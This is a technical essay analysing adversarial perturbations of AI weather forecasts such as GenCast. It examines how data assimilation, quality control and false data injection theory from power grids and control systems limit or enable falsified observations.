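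Unlike any real centre, this imaginary defender knows the natural variance exactly, and the variance never changes. For each target, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the smallest increase in noise that produced an extreme forecast, then calculated the chance of detecting an increase of that size. The average chance was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain.

The low detection rates partly reflect a strict test. Such a test detects extra noise at least as often as it raises a false alarm on clean data, so the result for rain implies a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 in 500. A centre could accept more false alarms. If it accepted them on 5% of analyses, and there were 5 million independent errors, the test would catch about 80% of attacks that raised the total standard deviation by 0.08%. If the 0.08% is a rise in variance, it would catch about 35%. A real test would do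 worse because errors at neighbouring points tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than independent ones.

The percentages almost certainly refer to growth in the total noise, and the detection rates also support this reading. If ε were only 0.25% of σ, T would rise by about a hundredth of its ordinary variation, and the test would detect attacks hardly more often than it raised false alarms. But DP-Attacker, one of the two older attacks used for comparison, reached the temperature threshold within the 0.25% limit on average, and the test detected 46% of its attacks.

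The 3% figure applies only to the smallest successful attacks. Imgrund and colleagues allowed the full 0.25% to hide Cyclone Amphan and move Hurricane Katrina, and they give no detection rates for those cases. The test would probably detect attacks of that size at least as often as it detected DP-Attacker's temperature perturbations, because it depends only on the amount of noise.

#### What the test leaves out

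T does not depend on where the changes are. Suppose an attacker leaves 99% of the grid points almost untouched and warms the other 1%, a single region of about 650 points, by 0.7σ. The expected rise in T is 0.5%, the same as for a perturbation of 0.07σ scattered over the whole globe. But a defender who averaged the errors over that region would see a clear difference, because independent errors at 650 points average out to about 4% of σ and the false warming is 70% of σ. This check would be less sensitive if natural errors extended across the region, and it would not detect a perturbation that alternated between warm and cold from point to point.

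The test also doesn't compare one variable with another. Air expands when it warms, so 1 °C of warming adds about 20 metres to the thickness of the layer between the 1000 and 500 hPa pressure levels. A grid that shows the warming without the extra thickness is physically inconsistent, even though each value may look normal. For a change of 0.07 °C, the mismatch is only about 1.4 metres, so a useful check would have to combine evidence from many places. Imgrund and colleagues accept that such checks might work, but point out that measurement errors make genuine observations somewhat inconsistent too, and that an anomaly detector could mistake real extreme weather for tampering.

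### The defence of attacking the grid

Imgrund and colleagues defend using the grid on the grounds that the noise limit is small and the defender they assume is strong. The small limit answers the objection that the changes are too large for one satellite to cause, since even 7% of the background error is plausible for a satellite with few competing observations. In one respect the attack is more restricted than a real one, because its changes to each variable must average zero over the globe, whereas a false calibration could push many measurements in the same direction. However, forecasting centres correct for systematic errors, which could remove some of a lasting shift.

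The imaginary defender is a response to the objection that anyone measuring the total noise would notice the attack. It knows more than a real forecasting centre does, but it checks only one total computed from millions of values. Real centres also compare individual instruments with the background forecast and with one another.

Neither argument shows that false data from one satellite could produce the pattern the attack needs. To test that directly, researchers would have to alter one satellite's measurements, run the assimilation, and compare the resulting change in the analysis with the perturbation the attack found. Imgrund and colleagues point instead to future models that include the assimilation step, which would let an attacker calculate gradients for the observations themselves. That would answer the objection for those models, but not for the GenCast experiments, which started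 from finished analyses.

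## What assimilation does to a false observation

An attacker who falsifies observations cannot set each grid value separately, because data assimilation determines how much each value changes. For small changes, a matrix called the gain describes how much of a false reading reaches the analysis and what shape the resulting error has.

### Deriving the gain

Take one temperature at one place. The background gives a value x_b with error variance b, and a thermometer gives a value y with error variance r. If the two errors are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, the most probable temperature is the x that minimises

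J(x) = (x − x_b)²/b + (y − x)²/r.

Each term is a penalty for disagreeing with one source, and the penalty is steeper for the more accurate source. Setting the slope of J to zero gives the analysis

x_a = x_b + [b/(b + r)] (y − x_b).

The observation's weight is w = b/(b + r), where b = σ_b² and r = σ_o². If the two variances are equal, the analysis moves halfway to the observation.

For a whole atmosphere, x becomes a list of every grid value, y a list of every observation, and three matrices enter the formula. B holds the background error covariances. Its diagonal gives the error variance of each grid value, and its other entries show which errors tend to occur together. If the background is too warm over Paris, it is probably too warm over Orléans as well, so the entry for that pair is positive. R holds the same information for the observations. H converts a grid into the observations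 it would produce, for example by interpolating to a station's position or by calculating the radiation a satellite would measure. The quantity to minimise is now

J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + (y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx),

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing. Setting the gradient to zero and rearranging gives

x_a = x_b + K(y − Hx_b), with K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹.

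K is the gain. HBHᵀ + R is the covariance that the departures should have, since each departure combines a background error with an observation error. Its inverse reduces the weight of departures that are usually large and accounts for overlap between observations. BHᵀ then spreads the correction to every grid value whose background error is correlated with the background error in the observed quantity. *Assessing the Influence of Observations in Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation Systems* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the gain, and *Observation influence diagnostic of a data assimilation system* (Cardinali, 2013) gives an equivalent form for ECMWF's 4D-Var.

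No centre of ECMWF's size writes K out in full. According to Cardinali, ECMWF was estimating about a billion values from about 25 million observations in 2011, so K would have had about 25 million billion entries. 4D-Var instead minimises J step by step, which gives the same result to the extent that the problem is linear.

### Which changes an attacker can reach

When an attacker adds false signals δy to the observations, the background stays the same, so every reachable perturbation has the form

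A(y + δy) − A(y) = Kδy.

Each column of K shows how the whole grid changes when one observation rises by one unit. An attacker can multiply the columns they control by any numbers and add up the results, but can't alter the columns themselves. *Partial analysis increments as diagnostic for LETKF data assimilation systems* (Diefenbach, Craig and colleagues, 2023) uses the same property to split a real analysis into the contribution of each observation.

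Someone who controls 1,000 readings therefore chooses 1,000 numbers, whereas the attack on GenCast chose more than 5 million for each of its two starting grids. The number of readings is less of an obstacle for someone who controls millions of satellite measurements. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on ECMWF's direct-observation model, reports that 4D-Var assimilates over 20 million observations every 12 hours, more than the number of values in one GenCast grid. But many of those observations have almost the same column, so controlling more of them adds few new patterns.

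The change that a single observation makes to the analysis is usually smooth. Suppose a lone thermometer reads 2 °C too high, its error variance equals the background's, and the correlation between background errors at two places falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2L²), with L = 200 km. The analysis becomes 1 °C too warm at the thermometer, 0.61 °C too warm 200 km away, 0.14 °C at 400 km and 0.01 °C at 600 km. An attacker can make this warming larger or turn it into cooling, but cannot give it a sharp edge or warm one grid point and cool the next.

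B also links different variables, so a false pressure reading can change the wind. In 4D-Var, the forecast model helps shape the response, which keeps it dynamically realistic. This helps the attacker in one way, because the perturbations they can produce through false observations tend to be physically consistent.

The gain also changes which direction is worth pushing in. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the grid. A small false signal changes the loss by about

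gᵀKδy = (Kᵀg)ᵀδy,

so the gradient with respect to the observations is Kᵀg. Cardinali (2009), in *Adjoint diagnostics of data assimilation systems*, uses this relation for an innocent purpose, to measure how observations affect forecast errors. Each entry of Kᵀg adds up the grid gradient over the area that one observation influences. Where g switches between positive and negative from point to point, the sum largely cancels, and the attacker loses most of what a grid-space attack would gain there.

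Assimilation systems built on ensembles can be even more restrictive. An ensemble Kalman filter estimates B from a set of slightly different forecasts, and without further adjustment every correction is a combination of the differences between those forecasts. Hu and colleagues explain that an ensemble of N members therefore allows corrections in at most N − 1 independent directions, however many observations there are. *What limits the number of observations that can be effectively assimilated* (Hotta and Ota, 2020) shows that ensemble size also limits the information the filter can extract from observations. Centres relax the limit with localisation, which restricts each observation's effect to its surroundings and lets different regions use different combinations. An attacker still has to work with patterns that resemble the day's plausible forecast errors.

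### Nonlinear 4D-Var and changing errors

The formula is exact only if H is linear and the error covariances do not depend on the observations, and neither condition quite holds. In 4D-Var, H includes a nonlinear forecast model that carries the state forward to the time of each observation, and the radiation a satellite measures does not rise in proportion to the amount of cloud or humidity.

ECMWF's 4D-Var, still the method in *IFS Documentation Cy50r1* (2026), deals with this by solving a linear version of the problem around its best estimate, updating the estimate, and repeating. *Nonlinear effects in 4D-Var* reports that these effects have grown over the years because models have become finer and centres rely more on observations that depend nonlinearly on the state. Repeating the solution handles these effects well, but each repetition takes time. Kδy still approximates the effect of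 a small false change well if K is calculated for that day's weather. Doubling a large false change may not double its effect, and quality control may reject it.

Background errors also depend on the weather, and K changes with them. *Influence matrix diagnostic of a data assimilation system* (Cardinali et al., 2004) examined buoys measuring surface pressure near a developing low over the North Atlantic on 13 February 2003. These buoys already had a strong influence on the analysis. Using the forecast model to work out where background errors would grow raised the ratio of background to observation error as much as threefold in some places. For a lone reading, raising that ratio from 1 to 3 would increase its weight from 0.5 to 0.9.

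The shape of the response varies too. In lecture slides from the University of Reading, a single temperature observation changed the analysis differently on two dates ten days apart. In ensemble systems, observations can also alter later gains because, as Hu and colleagues note, they affect the forecasts used to estimate the next cycle's background errors. A false signal that works one day may therefore have a different effect a few days later. But observations tend to have the most influence where the weather is developing quickly, which gives an attacker interested in storms an advantage.

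### How other readings dilute a false one

Suppose n thermometers stand at the same place, with independent errors whose variance equals that of the background. The background and each thermometer then have the same accuracy, so each gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). If k of the thermometers read too high by an amount f, the analysis is too high by

kf/(n + 1).

A false reading of +2 °C moves the analysis by 1 °C if it is the only reading, but by 2/11, or 0.18 °C, if there are nine genuine readings as well. If five of the ten are false by the same amount, the analysis moves by 10/11, or 0.91 °C. Redundancy therefore protects much less against several bad sources that agree than against one. Ten instruments offer much less protection if one organisation processes all their data than if their data are processed independently.

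Each extra reading also protects less than the one before. Diefenbach and colleagues make the same calculation and find that the second reading cuts the weight of the original by a third, while the tenth reading cuts it by only about 9%.

Real observations rarely duplicate each other so closely. Diefenbach and colleagues used the German weather service's regional system to assimilate 29 satellite measurements of reflected sunlight, each one alone and then together with a nearby balloon profile containing over 100 readings of temperature, wind and humidity. The satellite measurement's average effect on temperature was 30–50% larger without the balloon, so the balloon data reduced it by only a quarter to a third. The vertical shape of the effect hardly changed. The reduction was presumably limited because the balloon and the satellite measured different things. The number of observations around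 a false one is therefore a poor predictor of how much of its effect remains.

The effect of a false observation also depends on its distance from other observations. Cardinali gives an example with two observations at different places and equal error variances. If the background errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.9, a false +2 °C at one warms the analysis there by 0.75 °C and at the other by 0.56 °C, even though the other reading is correct. With no correlation, the changes are 1 °C and zero. A correct reading from a nearby station therefore reduces the error at the false one, but the analysis at the correct station becomes less accurate.

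### Repeating the false reading

An attacker could send the same false reading in every cycle. Suppose the weights stay fixed and the forecast model simply carries any error in the analysis into the next background. If the weight of the background is w_b and that of the false reading is w_f, the error after each cycle is

new error = w_b × old error + w_f × f.

If a lone reading is 2 °C too high in every cycle and both weights are one half, the error grows from 1 °C to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88 °C, and settles at 2 °C. The false reading also looks less odd each time, because the background moves towards it. Its departure from the background is 2 °C in the first cycle, 1 °C in the second and 0.5 °C in the third.

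If nine honest readings accompany the false one, the error rises from 0.18 °C to 0.2 °C and stays there. In general it settles at

w_f f/(1 − w_b),

which for equally accurate readings is kf/n. Because the weights add up to one, 1 − w_b is simply the total weight of the observations. The long-run error is therefore the average error of the observations, weighted by their influence, and the background no longer matters. Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, a set of slides from the UK's Met Office, derives the same result for a one-variable system with a model that adds no bias of its own.

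| False readings, each 2 °C too high | Error in the first analysis | Error after many cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1 of 10 | 0.18 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 5 of 10 | 0.91 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 10 of 10 | 1.82 °C | 2.0 °C |

Redundant observations give lasting protection against a false reading, while the background forecast only delays the damage. If a lone reading has a weight of 0.2 and is wrong by 2 °C in every cycle, the first analysis is wrong by only 0.4 °C, and the error takes ten cycles to reach 1.8 °C.

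A real forecast model also changes errors as it carries them forward. Eyre also considers a model that drifts back towards its own typical state over about three days. If that typical state is correct, a lone reading with a weight of 0.5 eventually causes an error of 1.8 °C instead of 2 °C, and one with a weight of 0.2 causes an error of 1.5 °C. The one-in-ten case hardly changes. Wind may matter more for a fixed station. At 10 m/s, air travels about 430 km in 12 hours, so the station keeps adding errors to new air in the model while its earlier errors move downwind, where other instruments can correct them. In unstable weather, however, an error can grow between analyses.

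#### Bias correction

The formula for the gain assumes that observation errors average zero, and a constant false offset breaks that assumption. Satellite measurements often have real offsets like this. *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler and colleagues, 2025) describes how many centres estimate and remove them during assimilation, using the model and uncorrected observations as a reference. At the Met Office, the correction had a halving time of two days in 2017, according to Eyre. A steady +2 °C on one satellite channel could therefore lose much of its effect within a week. The correction would remove less of a false signal that varied with the weather, because it describes each instrument's bias with only a few quantities.

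Bias correction can also weaken redundancy. Uncorrected observations, such as balloon readings, act as anchors that stop the system drifting. In Eyre's simplest case, with an unbiased model, the corrected satellite data end up with the same bias as the anchors. If the anchors were false, the satellite data would come to agree with them instead of contradicting them, so satellites corrected to the same reference aren't independent checks. One false station should have only a slight effect, since a centre estimates a satellite's correction from data over much of the globe.

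### Why fine patterns fade

Even if an attacker uses dense observations to set a separate false value every few kilometres, the gain also limits which patterns they can create, because it affects broad and fine patterns differently.

Suppose observations cover a region densely and evenly, and the error statistics are the same everywhere. Any pattern of false readings is then a sum of waves, and assimilation multiplies each wave by its own gain,

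G(λ) = b(λ)/[b(λ) + r].

λ is the wavelength, b(λ) is the power of the background errors at that wavelength, and r is the power of the observation noise. The formula is the wave version of the weight for a single reading, and it follows from the matrix Cardinali uses to measure observation influence. If observation errors at different places are unrelated, r is the same at every wavelength. But background errors are smooth, so b(λ) is large for long waves and tiny for short ones. For the correlation used above, exp(−d²/2L²), b(λ) is proportional to exp(−2π²L²/λ²).

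If r equals the largest value of b(λ), then

G(λ) = 1/[1 + exp(2π²L²/λ²)].

The table uses L = 200 km. Its last column shows how strong a false wave the attacker must put into the observations to leave a 0.07 °C wave in the analysis. If the background error is 1 °C, 0.07 °C is about the size of the GenCast budget.

| Wavelength | Gain | False signal needed for a change of 0.07 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 0.45 | 0.16 °C |
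| 1,000 km | 0.31 | 0.22 °C |
| 600 km | 0.10 | 0.7 °C |
| 400 km | 0.007 | 10 °C |

A broad warm area passes through assimilation fairly easily, but a pattern with a wavelength of 400 km loses more than 99% of its strength. On a one-degree grid, a pattern that alternates between warm and cold from point to point has a wavelength of about 220 km at the equator. Only about one ten-millionth of its strength remains after assimilation, so no believable false reading could produce it.

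The long-wave figures are fairly robust, but the short-wave ones depend heavily on the assumptions. With a correlation length of 100 km, the gain at 400 km rises from 0.007 to 0.23. With the original length but a tenth of the observation noise, it is 0.07. Cardinali and colleagues give a length of about 180 km for humidity in ECMWF's 2003 system, which would make the gain 0.018. A real background also has more small-scale error than this formula allows, especially near fronts and storms.

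The smoothing also depends on how the centre describes its observation errors. If it assumes that they are as smooth as background errors, r falls at short wavelengths along with b(λ), and the gain is one half for every wave. Cardinali finds the same with two observations, whose influence is the same when both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.9 as when neither has any. A centre that extracts more fine detail from its satellites therefore also lets more false detail through.

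Whether smoothing would defeat a particular attack also depends on the grid. FABLE, the attack designed to preserve natural-looking patterns, favours fine detail, but it used a version of FourCastNet with grid points about 5.6° apart. The finest pattern that grid could hold had a wavelength of about 1,250 km at the equator. The gain at that wavelength is 0.38, so much of the pattern would survive. GenCast's one-degree grid and FourCastNet's quarter-degree grid can hold much finer patterns, which smoothing would nearly erase. How much of the GenCast attack would remain depends on how much of its effect came from the long waves.

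### Measured influence at ECMWF

The examples use assumed weights, but Cardinali and colleagues estimated the real ones in ECMWF's operational system. They defined an observation's influence as how much the analysis changes at that observation's place and time when the reading changes by one unit. If the influence is 0.2, a reading that is 2 °C too high raises the analysis there by 0.4 °C. The background's influence at that point is the remaining 0.8.

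In one analysis from 13 February 2003, about 1.5 million observations had an average influence of 15%, and the background had the other 85%. Cardinali (2009) found an observation influence of only 7% for the system of January 2008. Cardinali (2013) found 18% for October 2011, when each analysis used about 25 million observations. The latest of these figures is 15 years old, and they show no steady trend that could be extended to the present. Eyre gives a somewhat newer value of about 20% for the Met Office's global system, estimated from how much assimilation reduces the mismatch with the observations.

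False data can move the analysis by more than these percentages, which are averages for changing one observation while the others stay the same. In the example with ten thermometers, each has an influence of only 9%, but together they move the analysis by 91% of any error they share. As Cardinali points out, the background is also built partly from earlier observations, so an attacker who keeps sending false data gradually gains some control over the other 82%.

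The summed influence of all observations measures how many independent features of the atmosphere they determine. This total grew from about 220,000 in 2003 to 4.5 million in 2011, although the average influence per observation barely changed. By 2011 the observations could shape far more of the analysis, but mostly through large numbers of readings that each had little influence.

Influence varies a lot from place to place. For surface pressure, Cardinali found values of about 0.2 in Europe and North America, where stations are dense, and close to 1 at isolated polar sites. Scattered reports in the storm tracks of the North Atlantic and North Pacific also had a strong influence, as did aircraft on isolated ocean routes. Drifting buoys had the highest average influence of any observation type, because they are accurate and few other observations are nearby. Some calculated values exceeded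 1, which is impossible if observation errors are independent. An approximation that made the calculation feasible caused this, so the highest values are less reliable than the rest.

An observation with high influence gives an attacker strong control over a small part of the analysis. A false reading from an isolated polar station can move the analyzed pressure nearby almost all the way to the false value, but the result is a single smooth bump, far from most cities. False satellite data changes the analysis much less at each place, but can change it at thousands of places at once. For a forecast a few days ahead, the usefulness of either to an attacker also depends on whether the affected air is where a small error will grow.

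## Whether coordinated false data can pass quality control

The gain acts only on readings that quality control accepts, so an attacker also has to get false data past checks that centres designed to catch faulty instruments. A range check catches readings that are physically impossible for the place and season. Comparison with earlier reports catches sudden jumps and values that never change, and comparison with neighbouring stations catches readings that differ from those nearby. A temperature jump at a Paris airport in April 2026 stood out from readings nearby. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it made the station warmer than anywhere else in the city and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

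The background check accepts a reading if its departure d is not too large for the errors that the centre expects:

|d| ≤ t√(σ_b² + σ_o²).

If the background and the instrument each have a typical error of 1 °C, departures normally have a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. With t = 4, the check would accept departures of up to four standard deviations, or 5.7 °C. Centres can't make t very small, because some of the readings that depart most from the background show a storm that the last forecast missed.

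Assimilation can also reduce the weight of outliers that pass quality control. In the basic formula, the penalty for a mismatch grows with its square, so one extreme reading can shift the analysis substantially. A centre can use a penalty that grows more slowly beyond a certain point, so that a reading with no support from the background or other observations has little influence.

These checks work well against faults because instruments rarely break in the same way at the same time, but an attacker who controls several sources can make their false data agree.

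### A theorem from power grids

The clearest account of this problem comes from electricity networks. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from meter readings, much as a forecasting centre estimates the state of the atmosphere. With x now standing for the state of the network, y for the meter readings and H for the matrix that links them, the control centre finds the best fit,

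x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWy,

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residuals, y − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if they are too large overall. Unlike a departure, a residual compares a reading with a fit that the reading has already influenced.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat the alarm. The attacker picks any false change c to the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes

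(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(y + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the residuals become

y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂.

The attack leaves the residuals exactly as they were, however large c is. No test that uses only the residuals can detect the change, because the false readings are the ones that untampered meters would have given if the state had been x + c.

#### Three sensors

Suppose we want to estimate the temperatures of two layers of air, a lower one at 10 °C and an upper one at 0 °C. Each layer has its own thermometer, and a satellite measures the average of the two. The correct readings would be 10, 0 and 5. An attacker who wants the lower layer to look 4 °C warmer sends 14, 0 and 7. These readings are consistent with each other because they are what the instruments would show if the lower layer were at 14 °C.

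If the attacker doesn't control the satellite, it still reads 5 °C while the two thermometers imply an average of 7 °C, so at least one reading must be wrong. If the three instruments are equally accurate, the best-fit temperatures are 13.3 °C and −0.7 °C, with residuals of 0.7 °C for each thermometer and −1.3 °C for the satellite. Whether the 2 °C mismatch raises an alarm depends on how large the instruments' errors usually are. It stands out if each is usually within 0.2 °C, but not if errors of 1 °C are common.

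The mismatch also does not show which reading is false. The genuine satellite reading has the largest residual here, so a centre that discarded the worst-fitting reading would keep the false one from the thermometer. Liu and colleagues note that power engineers already knew of a similar problem, in which several related errors make a good reading look like the worst one.

An honest sensor exposes the attack only if c would change its reading. If the attacker warms the lower layer by 4 °C and cools the upper one by 4 °C, the average measured by the satellite stays at 5 °C. The attacker then needs to falsify only the two thermometers, because the honest satellite reading is consistent with theirs. Real satellite measurements can also miss changes that cancel out in this way.

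#### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns, can always carry out some hidden attack. In their largest test network, a standard simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, this is about 820 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs far fewer. Ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen variable, and four were enough at the weakest point. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters needed 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

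The numbers are small because each meter measures only a small part of the grid, so an attacker hiding a change in one place has to falsify only the meters that measure that place. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also notes that hidden attacks generally need many coordinated changes, but that the structure of H sometimes makes a few sufficient. This structure also helps the defender. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes how securing the right set of meters rules out every hidden attack on chosen parts of the state.

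### What the background changes

A power grid has at least as many meters as unknowns, so the readings alone determine the state, and any surplus readings serve as checks. Weather forecasting has far fewer observations than unknowns, so the background supplies the missing information.

Mathematically, the background works like one extra sensor for every grid value, so it can be used to detect any c. To leave no trace, an attacker would have to add Hc to the observations and c to the background, which is held inside the forecasting centre. Someone who controls only observations can't do this in a single cycle, so they can't use the theorem to hide an attack perfectly. Instead, they have to make the false departures look like ordinary ones.

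How ordinary they look depends on whether they agree. The covariance that departures should have is S = HBHᵀ + R, and a joint test of all the departures d calculates

dᵀS⁻¹d.

This version of the chi-square test accounts for correlated errors. Without an attack, the average of its statistic equals the number of observations, and adding false data a raises that average by aᵀS⁻¹a. The table uses the earlier example of ten thermometers in one place, with typical errors of 1 °C in the background and in each thermometer. The detection rates are approximate and assume a 5% false-alarm rate.

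| False readings among the ten | Average of the test (10 without an attack) | Chance of detection | Change in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 °C too high | 13.6 | 20% | 0.18 °C |
| Five, each 2 °C too high | 20.9 | 60% | 0.91 °C |
| Nine, each 2 °C too high | 16.5 | 35% | 1.64 °C |
| Ten, each 2 °C too high | 13.6 | 20% | 1.82 °C |
| Five 2 °C too high, five 2 °C too low | 50 | Over 99% | None |

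Ten matching false readings are no easier to detect than one, although they move the analysis ten times as far. The attack is easiest to detect when half the readings are false, because they then contradict the other half. When all ten are 2 °C too high, they look like accurate readings on a day when the background is 2 °C too cold, and backgrounds are sometimes that wrong. But the background still limits the size of the error. If all ten were 5 °C too high, the test would detect the attack more than nine times in ten.

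False data also does more damage for the same effort when the false readings agree with each other. *A Study Of Optimal False Information Injection Attack On Dynamic State Estimation* (Lu and Niu, 2017) works out how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of random falsification among several sensors. The errors do the most harm when they are perfectly correlated. By the paper's formula, perfectly correlated errors in ten equally accurate sensors make the typical error in the resulting estimate about three times as large as independent errors would.

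In a linear system the joint test needs no extra computation, because its value is the minimum of the function J that assimilation already minimises. However, the total for a whole analysis would be useless against a local attack, because with 20 million observations it normally varies by about 6,000, which would hide the increases in the table. A centre would have to calculate the test value separately for each region or group of instruments.

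### Staying hidden for many cycles

The background limits what an attacker can do in one cycle, but repeated false data gradually shift it. Control engineers have studied this in Kalman filters, which estimate a changing state by alternating between a short forecast and a correction with the gain. They use these filters to track vehicles and run machinery, usually with an alarm for unusual departures. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) is an early analysis of how false sensor data could destabilise such a system without setting off the alarm.

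Take a single temperature and suppose the attacker controls every sensor that measures it. Let E be the error already in the analysis, and let the forecast model multiply errors by α in each cycle. The next background is then wrong by αE. If the attacker makes the next reading wrong by αE + m, its departure changes only by m, and the new error is

new E = αE + wm,

where w is the weight of the reading. The attacker keeps m small enough to look ordinary in every cycle and lets the error build up behind it.

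With w at one half and m at 1 °C, the total error never exceeds 2.5 °C if the model damps errors with α = 0.8. After ten cycles, the error reaches 5 °C if the model keeps errors the same size (α = 1), and 13 °C if α = 1.2. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the general condition for linear systems: a hidden error can grow without limit only if the system amplifies some pattern of error and the attack can produce that pattern.

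The atmosphere amplifies many patterns of error, which is why forecasts get worse with time. But an error stops growing once it is as large as the difference between two unrelated days of weather, and range checks would reject the readings needed to sustain a larger one. The amplified patterns also move and change with the weather.

False data have to change as the atmosphere does. Khazraei and Pajic (2023) point out in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* that a constant a = Hc does not stay hidden in a changing system. A false area of low pressure would have to travel and deepen as a real one would, and new observations would have to report it in each place it reached. Their results extend hidden attacks to nonlinear systems, but assume an attacker who controls all the sensors and knows the model. They also concern automatically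 controlled machines, where false data cause the controller to push the machine off course. The atmosphere has no such controller, so only the part about estimation applies to weather forecasting.

#### One honest sensor

An honest sensor of the same quantity changes the result a great deal. Let the background, the false reading and an honest reading each have a weight of one third. The honest reading pulls the analysis back towards the truth, so

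new E = (2/3)αE + m/3.

With α = 1.2 and m = 1 °C, the error now levels off at 1.7 °C instead of growing past 13 °C. The background is 2 °C too warm in every cycle, so the untampered sensor keeps showing a departure of about −2 °C. Staff would see that two instruments persistently disagree, but they would still have to work out which one was right.

In *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, Khazraei and Pajic study linear systems with limited noise, using an estimator that takes a short run of sensor data and no background. They prove that an attacker can hide an arbitrarily large error at one moment from this estimator only if the honest sensors could not determine the state by themselves. Honest weather observations are too few to determine every grid value, so the background has to protect the remaining values from false data.

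Authentication can supply the honest data. The same paper shows that authenticating sensor messages only occasionally can keep the hidden error within limits. Miao and colleagues suggest a less demanding measure, in which sensors transform their readings with a secret matrix so that false data designed for the original readings no longer fit. Both methods protect data on the way to the centre, but they don't help if the instrument's owner falsifies the reading before sending it.

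#### Small errors add up in the records

An attack that looks normal in each cycle may still be detectable over many cycles. If departures normally vary by 1.4 °C, a steady shift of 1 °C would not stand out in any one cycle. Averaged over 18 cycles (nine days at two analyses a day), it would be three standard deviations from the expected mean. ECMWF's departure statistics could reveal such a shift, but an attacker who needs only a false forecast for a single day could finish long before enough cycles had accumulated.

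*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) analyzes this trade-off without assuming a particular alarm. It calls an attack strictly stealthy if no possible test could detect it better than guessing, and it calculates how much damage an attacker can do at a given level of detectability. The attacker in the paper falsifies the control signal, not the sensor readings, so the figures don't apply to weather data. The general lesson still applies, which is that noise can hide some tampering, but more tampering gives the defender more evidence.

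### How far the other premises carry over

The background limits how large an error can be at first without looking unusual. Having many independent instruments mostly raises the number of sources an attacker needs to falsify. A false warm layer over western Europe would have to agree with data from balloons, aircraft, surface stations and several satellites, which belong to many organisations. An attacker with a single satellite could falsify a huge number of measurements and still be contradicted by every other instrument measuring the same air.

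Whether coordinated false data can pass quality control depends on how many independent sources can detect the chosen pattern, which may be far fewer than the number observing the region. Instruments whose data pass through one compromised centre count as a single source. The number could be small over a remote ocean, or for a change that satellites can't resolve vertically. A large total number of instruments doesn't guarantee safety, since in the power-grid results an attack sometimes needed only four of 1,122 meters. Uncorrupted readings also have to be accurate enough to clearly contradict the false data.

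Some defences work only if most sources are genuine. Khazraei and Pajic note that estimators designed to withstand false data, even at best, typically assume that fewer than half the sensors give false data. Down-weighting outliers works against a few false readings, but when most of the readings in an area are false and agree with each other, the genuine ones become the outliers and lose weight.

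Changing error covariances also hinder the attacker, who needs S to know which departures will look ordinary. S changes with the weather and with the observations that arrive. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in vehicles. An attacker without a model of the system cannot directly ensure that the false data stay below the alarm threshold, but can keep them small enough to stay below it in every direction.

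That caution limits the size of the attack. In the example with ten thermometers, departures vary much more when all the readings move together than when they move apart. An attacker who knows this can make a shared shift 3.3 times as large as one who has to allow for the worst direction. In that study the covariance was also fixed, so an attacker could learn it by watching. An attacker who doesn't know the day's covariances therefore has to make a smaller change or take a greater risk of detection, but a hidden weather attack is still possible.

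Nonlinear measurement is a weaker obstacle than it seems. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer article with the same title as their first, accept that their linear attack might have less effect on large grids, where nonlinear behaviour matters more. They add that the attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns, and that experienced operators might notice something wrong. But they also show that because a control centre normally tolerates some measurement error, an attacker can inject some error even when they cannot hide the attack perfectly.

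If h is a nonlinear function that converts a state into readings, the hidden change becomes

a = h(x + c) − h(x).

It now depends on the true state x as well as on c, so the attacker has to know roughly what the unaltered readings would be. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains why the attack still works. A residual test measures how far the readings lie from the set of all readings that the physics allows, so false readings inside that set pass, whatever its shape.

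Xiao and Weng also showed, on simulated networks with 14 to 200 nodes, that an attacker can learn the shape of this set from past measurements without a detailed model of the grid. A general-purpose neural network was not guaranteed to produce consistent false data, even if it reproduced the real data perfectly, so they built the known form of the physical equations into theirs. The same task would be much larger for satellite data, because each measurement mixes the effects of cloud, humidity and temperature. This nonlinearity makes the attacker's calculation harder, but it doesn't give the defender a new way to tell false data from true.

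### No test with real assimilation

No published study appears to have put deliberately false observations through a weather assimilation system and measured how many passed quality control. The evidence comes from power grids, vehicles and simple equations, all far smaller than a forecasting system. The grid results are simulations, so they show what is mathematically possible but not how often operators would miss false data.

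The closest related study concerns faults. *Correcting biased observation model error in data assimilation* (2016) added severe errors to observations of a 40-variable system that imitates some of the chaotic behaviour of the atmosphere. The errors represented clouds blocking a satellite's view, and the filter treated the blocked observations as clear. The study's method then used 10,000 observations to learn to correct such errors. Nobody had chosen the errors to agree with one another or to change a particular forecast, so the method's success is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

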